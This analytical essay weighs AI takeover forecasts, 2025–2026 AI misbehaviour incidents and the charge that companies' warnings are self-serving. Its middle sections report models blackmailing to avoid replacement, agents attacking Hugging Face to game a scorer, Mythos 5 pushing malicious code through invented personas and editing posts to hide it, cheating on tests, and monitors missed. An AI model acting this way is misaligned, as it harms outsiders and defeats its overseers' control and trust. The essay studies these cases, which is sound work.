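The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for a system that could replace a company's programmers had slipped to late 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028.

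Then, on 5 November, the evaluator METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

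Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put real progress five months ahead of "AI 2027" on that measure. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

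This is the best evidence so far for the takeover scenarios, but it comes from one company and is weaker than the headline suggests. Under different assumptions about test difficulty, METR's 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be little to explain. METR called the 80% a guess, and the public report leaves out the evidence for its conclusion that growth in computing power was not the cause. The forecasters also don't yet know why their model failed to predict the result, so they should be cautious about the model that replaces it.

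Kapoor and colleagues have evidence from July that seems to point the other way. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves very fast, and messy ones where success is a matter of judgement. METR's score comes mostly from tests with checkable answers.

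The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed researchers up long before it can replace them. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most five times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. To reach Agent-4's fiftyfold speed-up, the human share has to fall to 2% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor's case now depends heavily on the last of the human work being hard to automate, and "AI 2027" requires AI to take it over within months.

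| Prediction | Takeover scenarios | "Normal technology" | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does very well on checkable problems | Yes | Yes | It does |
| Most of the economy changes slowly | Yes, until superintelligence | Yes, for decades | It has so far |
| AI does open-ended research without people | Around 2027 in "AI 2027" | Doubtful | Reviewers rejected its papers |
| AI's speed-up of research keeps growing | Yes, to 50 times or more | Bottlenecks limit it | About 1.7 times at one company |
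| Ordinary controls hold against superhuman AI | No | AI stays controllable | Nobody can test this yet |

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more careful about how much they claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. That is consistent with the joint text, but it means the framework does not cover the event that most worries the other side. He also predicted that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani have founded a research group, STABL, which will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research.

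Narayanan could still be right that factories, hospitals and governments will take decades to change, even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. If none has arrived by 2030, the AI Futures Project will have been badly wrong about speed, but that won't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they gave no date.

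## 2025 and 2026: how each side reads cases of AI misbehaviour

When LeCun and Russell argued in 2019, there was very little evidence about whether trained AI systems would act like the coffee robot. There is much more now. Since May 2025, AI companies and a British government institute have described models that threatened people in staged tests, and others that attacked real organisations while trying to pass a test. Few people on either side dispute the main events, but the two sides disagree about what they imply for more capable systems.

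### Blackmail in an invented company

The first case to become famous is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. Testers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that an engineer, also fictional, was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless he kept it running, and it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values.

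That June, Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. In one of them, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. (The Jerusalem Post gave this as "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but it refers to repeated runs of a single scenario.)

The obvious objection is that Anthropic contrived the scenario. In the original test it deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and a system trained on a vast amount of fiction could guess that blackmail makes the better story. One result from the June study counts against a simple version of this objection. When Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55% of runs, compared with 7% when it wrote that it was in a test. But the runs weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so the gap doesn't prove that believing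 the scenario was real made the model more likely to choose blackmail.

Anthropic later accepted something like the sceptics' explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil", and that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail. If so, developers can train away a specific bad behaviour once they know about it. The explanation is less reassuring about behaviour nobody has found yet, because a model with access to real email does as much damage imitating a villain as it would if it had a villain's motives. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described agents that altered records and hid a change to some code.

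### Attacks on real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a task with access to tools, was meant to work alone in a sealed environment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to message one another. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

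According to OpenAI, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack by unknown parties. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and said the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

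The agents' conduct only partly matches the power-seeking argument. They collected passwords and access because these were useful, as the argument implies they would. But some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others, which is unexpected if they were trying to preserve themselves.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. It had run seven models through a hacking challenge on a simulated network, 122 times in total, with the developers' safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

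In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, though it thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

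Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases the company found in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, although they had one.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal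 and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

### Did the tests create the behaviour?

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* took the sceptical view that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but that testers can easily set them up to attack. AISI partly conceded this, saying that in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and that nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI's test had a similar flaw, since its designers estimate that 30–40% of the software targets could not be beaten within the rules.

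The evidence mostly suggests that impossible tasks and hacking exercises are not the whole explanation, because models have also misbehaved when a task was solvable or had nothing to do with hacking. AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. In May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete that depended on files the agent couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the company's network controls to get them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. Customers, too, will often unknowingly ask for things that cannot be done.

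Sceptics have a better argument in how rare such cases are. After finding its four cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to attack anyone. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which is a fairer number to compare with the four. Four in 9.2 million is still a very low rate, but Claude did nearly all of the review.

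Risk-focused researchers reply that the behaviour recurs across companies. Google and Meta have reported incidents in which their models reached real outside systems, and milder cheating is common. In July UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities. This pattern makes it hard to blame one company's training, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use because most of the serious cases come from hacking tests with the safeguards off.

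### Did the models think nobody was real?

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. This suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that the model was playing a game and would have stopped if it had known the people were real. UK AISI tested this explanation directly and published the results in October, with a summary titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

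Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from just before it submitted its malicious code. Models on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, and the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. This time a simulator produced the responses to the model's actions, so the model could not reach anyone.

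With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet after only about four additions, it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately, saying that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model not to attack, and the count fell to 3 runs out of 25. The drop was large, and sceptics could fairly say that a plain prohibition was most of what was needed. The result also suggests that the model responded better to a rule than to knowing that someone would get hurt. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be a lot for a company running thousands of agents.

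The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. For instance, one argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects contain one. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on evidence they admit is indirect, that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task.

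A model that sincerely mistakes reality for a test is still a concern if it can do so during real work. OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed a model suspecting that it was in a simulation. Such a mistake is also a poor explanation for what happened at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined in because they thought it would help the group.

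#### Are newer models better?

If the cause is a fault in training, later models should improve as developers correct it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main reason the models gave when they did not try.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
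|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
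| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Neither trend is easy to interpret. Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would in a real situation. The newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which may have made them behave better. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

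XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. AISI says it cannot confidently credit training. GPT-5.5's score of zero isn't very reassuring either, since that model mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail.

### Is it just bad security?

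LeCun blamed the July incidents on leaky sandboxes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise stressed that Anthropic's cases began with a wrongly configured test, "not a model deciding to break out". AISI had given its agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything.

On this reading, fixing the flaw should fix the problem, and OpenAI unintentionally tested this. In early July it discovered that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software. It took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a previously unknown flaw and were using it to reach the internet. The bugs that let the agents out don't explain why they kept looking for more.

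Still, ordinary security could have prevented most of the damage. On 27 June an alarm had alerted OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the same server, and they decided to let the test continue. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this in favour of conventional controls, which seem to have failed here because people didn't apply them.

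Nate Soares instead told the Associated Press that people should take the attack as "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). The case for better containment is strong whoever is right. Soares's conclusion also assumes that containment will fail against more capable models, and an attack on badly monitored systems is only modest evidence for that.

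### Do the publishers gain?

A story about an AI that outsmarts its developers also advertises the AI. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear for commercial advantage. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, reported doubts about OpenAI's account within a week of its announcement.

If the companies had invented or inflated these stories, outsiders should have trouble confirming them. Instead, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. AISI sells no models, and its report was embarrassing for AISI itself. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. (Greenblatt, one of the three, already thought an AI takeover was a serious danger, so he was hardly neutral about the wider question.)

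OpenAI controlled what the investigators could look at. It set the dates, could remove non-public information, and excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them. These are good reasons to want more independent investigators, but they don't cast much doubt on whether the attack happened.

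### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August Anthropic published a report concluding that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In a review published on 20 October, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

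Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can cite METR, an outside evaluator, which agreed after a summer of alarming headlines that the present risk was low. METR's criticism of the evidence doesn't contradict this, because failing to rule out misalignment is different from finding a dangerous amount of it.

Risk-focused researchers can point to the reason given for the low risk, which is that the models are weak. A risk that is low for that reason will not stay low as models improve, and METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's are improving faster than before. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The incidents give that doubt some support, since Anthropic thinks one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

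Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone relying on the public version would therefore probably be more reassured than METR was.

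## 2025 and 2026: the charge that warnings serve the companies that issue them

Some readers took even AI companies' published accounts of their own models' misbehaviour as advertising. By then the suspicion that these companies profit from fear came up regularly in American politics, largely because of Jensen Huang and David Sacks. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models. Sacks is an investor who oversaw AI policy at the White House until March 2026. Both mostly criticised Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei.

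### Huang against Amodei

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Asked about this in Paris on 11 June, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports Huang's view that Amodei considered AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should. Huang wanted companies to develop AI openly rather than build it "in a dark room" and then vouch for its safety.

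Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed this and that he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. On a 30 July podcast, Amodei called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that he also spoke about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within about four years. Amodei said this was why he got angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down.

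Huang inferred his charge from the policies Amodei supported and quoted no statement in which Amodei asked for a monopoly. Checking the charge therefore means examining those policies.

Huang argued that more productive companies hire more people, so new jobs replace those that disappear. That has usually been true of whole economies, but junior office workers could still have a bad decade. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, but AI's small effect on total employment so far favours Huang's view.

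Their disagreement about China involves money more directly, because Anthropic supports limits on exports of advanced chips and those limits cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", and Anthropic responded by restating its support for export controls.

Huang returned to the subject in July 2026 in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, urging officials to ignore "science fiction" and to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He called both human extinction and the loss of half of American jobs "complete nonsense". Without naming anyone, he added that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

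His own company, Nvidia, had a lot at stake that week. The White House's science adviser had just accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology, probably with the help of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department was investigating possible illegal exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Axios also noted that Nvidia had already won approval to resume selling some AI chips to China.

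### Sacks against Clark

President-elect Trump named David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). In October 2025, while Sacks held that post, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" and admitting he was afraid of it. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

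Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed and no other major AI company had publicly supported. Clark said Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said thresholds could protect start-ups.

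Reuters reported that Sacks left the czar's post on 26 March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Daily Signal lists Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen among the council's members. Sacks was therefore an outside adviser by April, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release. Small (2026) reported that Sacks and other critics accused Anthropic of using safety warnings for regulatory capture, and that critics called the announcement a marketing ploy.

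Sacks was still an adviser in August, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on "All-In", a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei then wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

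Sacks answered that any regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that new models would have to wait for approval while China carried on developing AI. He said Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize".

In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He granted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. His comparison shows that regulation can leave plenty of competition, but a restaurant is far cheaper to start than a frontier lab. Sacks's queues would depend on how long the tests took and which models needed them, and neither man said much about that.

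### Three different charges

Sacks's charge is regulatory capture, while others accuse the companies of hype or of distracting people from harms the companies already cause. Alexander separates these three charges in his October 2026 rebuttal and thinks capture is the most popular. The charges need separate tests because each, if true, implies different company behavior.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company may obtain rules that keep rivals out, or gain influence over the officials who enforce the rules. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. Regulation that suits a big company counts as capture only if it serves the company at the expense of the public it is supposed to protect.

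In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how moral campaigners and profiteers can end up supporting the same law. Baptists wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them closed to get rid of competition. Because the Baptists were sincere, they gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Andreessen applied the model to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers.

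The two groups part company over the details. A Baptist also wants the police to stop illegal Sunday sales, and a bootlegger certainly does not. The fine print of a company's proposals is therefore more informative than its speeches. (One company can also contain both sorts of people, or one executive can be both.)

| Charge | How warnings would pay | What this predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Fear leads to rules that hurt rivals more than the company | The company wants rules that burden small or open-weight developers, and opposes exemptions |
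| Hype | A product that could end the world sounds worth buying | People with something to sell warn the most, and exaggerate what their products can do |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction crowds out present harms | The company avoids discussing present harms and resists laws about them |

Some of these charges conflict. Huang complains that warnings scare companies away from using AI, and Baker complains that they turn the public against AI and its data centres. If Huang and Baker are right, fear hurts sales, and the charge that warnings are sales hype is mostly wrong. A critic could reply that warnings hurt the industry but help Anthropic within it, though this would require evidence that customers choose Claude because it sounds dangerous.

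### What executives said before they had companies

Alexander's best evidence against the charge of hype is that Amodei was discussing catastrophic AI risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

In 2017 Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs that would coordinate with an international body. In Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei therefore held the ideas he promotes in 2026 long before he owned shares in Anthropic.

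Sam Altman's record is similar but less clear-cut. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding, he made the remark about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence that a senator read to him in 2023. But by May 2015 he was planning to start a laboratory and suggesting to Elon Musk that someone other than Google should build the technology first.

These dates refute the claim that the executives invented the danger to sell products they already had. They are much weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. The Baptists in Yandle's model believed what they preached, and a person who sincerely feared AI in 2013 can still favour rules in 2026 that suit his company. Alexander calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", but even if Amodei is sincere, his company may still gain from his warnings, and those gains may affect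 what it asks for.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

If fear of AI were mainly a sales pitch, people outside the companies should be noticeably less worried than people inside them. Alexander cites the worried answers in Katja Grace's 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. He gives no separate figure for researchers at AI companies, so the survey doesn't establish his claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". In Severin Field's smaller survey, respondents in industry were slightly less worried than academics.

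Some people have risked or given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". A staged resignation would not explain the warnings from Kokotajlo or from Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%.

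People who leave an AI company unworried about extinction don't usually announce it, so the number of former employees who voice worry is weak evidence of how common the worry is. Outsiders have interests too. They may want donations, readers or influence, and Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo. But these interests don't depend on selling more AI, so the charge of hype can't explain why outsiders worry.

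Alexander also argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". It would be risky, because a company that compares its product to a weapon invites the government to treat it as one. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. But a strategy with serious drawbacks can still make money overall, so this argument is weaker than his argument from dates.

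### Whom would the rules burden?

Anthropic has an obvious motive for keeping rivals out. It went public on 19 November 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 27 times the $65 billion of annualised revenue that Kahn reported in August. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that unless revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast, the company cannot afford for AI to stop being an oligopoly. Cheap open-weight models are an obvious threat to it. (Fortune reported in October that each of the seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the personal motive but not the company's.)

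The rules Anthropic has publicly supported mostly don't fit the motive critics attribute to it. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, would require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's August revenue was 130 times the $500 million threshold. Most start-ups would be exempt, the opposite of what one would expect if Anthropic were seeking regulatory capture.

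The exemption is less helpful to companies that might overtake Anthropic. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but 0.03% from one earning $65 billion. A well-funded start-up could also pass the research threshold before selling anything. Large developers of open-weight models have a further problem, also raised by SB 1047, because other people can remove their safeguards. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, but the same rules would probably be harder on them.

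Export controls are a better example for the critics than any safety law, though Sacks rarely mentions them. They directly slow Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, and they cost Anthropic very little. Anthropic defends them on grounds of national security and democracy, and many people with no financial stake in the company agree. But its principles and profits coincide more closely on export controls than on any other policy.

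Part of OpenAI's record fits the charge and part contradicts it. The licences Altman proposed in 2023 could have protected established companies, but a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed real costs on large developers. In June 2026 it published its own plan for federal rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The timing shows that OpenAI wanted to influence the rules, as nearly every large company does, but it does not show whom OpenAI wanted the rules to hurt.

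### Anthropic's leaked bill

Private lobbying is a better test of this charge than public proposals, because a company has less reason to perform in private. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it represented the June framework, but the two differ in important ways.

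| Subject | Anthropic in public, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory independent tests | Evaluators certify themselves, and labs may pay them |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The government has authority to block or delay it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a "rigorous" federal law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

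The Miami Herald is the source for the public position on state laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The draft would let a court block a model for 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

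Safety advocates were furious about the draft bill. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked on SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available, and said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

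Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft bill as a starting point for discussion. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the damage thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and that some members of Congress would reject any bill that left state laws alone. He promised to narrow the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

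Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable for a company that had already quarrelled with the White House and had a model restricted. But self-certified evaluators are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI could kill everyone, because someone mainly concerned with preventing that would want strict inspectors.

The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's version of the charge, though. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks Anthropic wants strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In this case Anthropic privately asked for lenient rules, and Rijo reports that the draft kept the $500 million revenue test. If the draft suggests capture, it is the other kind, in which a company has too much influence over its inspectors. That would benefit Google and OpenAI as much as Anthropic.

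Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees a similar preference for weak rules in Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 after it "publicly opposed" SB 1047. That simplifies Anthropic's position, since the company eventually said SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But in both cases it argued for a lighter burden on itself, which ordinary self-interest explains without any plan to exclude competitors.

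### Does fear sell?

Some history supports the hype charge. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because people might misuse it. It released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Naureckas quotes the journalist Brian Phillips, in *The AI Mythos* (2026), as saying that "wildly overwrought claims" have driven the industry from the beginning, many of them about the destructive power of its products.

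The warning about Claude Mythos was harder to dismiss. According to Small, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and Anthropic gave access to only about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Such an announcement is excellent publicity, and limiting release to the world's richest customers is not a great sacrifice. But the danger was real. In July another Mythos model attacked real people and organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. An accurate warning can also be good advertising, so its publicity value doesn't show whether the company exaggerated.

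Sales figures don't help much either. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. Kahn attributes the growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools, which customers can judge by whether the code works. Fear may have contributed, but nobody has measured how much. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, a 1% effect on the share price would be worth $17.5 billion to its owners, so even a small effect could be a strong incentive to issue warnings.

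A passage about catastrophic AI in the prospectus for Anthropic's public offering is weak evidence of what its executives believe. Investors can sue over risks that a company hid, so its lawyers have a reason to list even unlikely disasters.

### Do warnings hide present harms?

In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that technology leaders have to tell investors that AI will transform the world, which makes it hard for them to explain why private companies should control it. He says they avoid this problem by funding ethics centres and voluntary safety work instead of accepting enforceable laws. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) similarly calls the remedies in Amodei's September essay on slowing down "relatively toothless".

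The charge has some merit. Frontier labs have put much less political effort into state laws about jobs, data centres and children's use of chatbots than into laws about catastrophic risk. The leaked bill also shows how a company can publicly ask for regulation while privately seeking a weaker version.

The jobs dispute, however, fits the distraction charge badly. A company trying to distract people from harm to ordinary workers would not predict that half of all entry-level office jobs might disappear, and Huang attacked Amodei for talking about that harm too much. The leaked bill also left states free to pass child-safety laws. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms.

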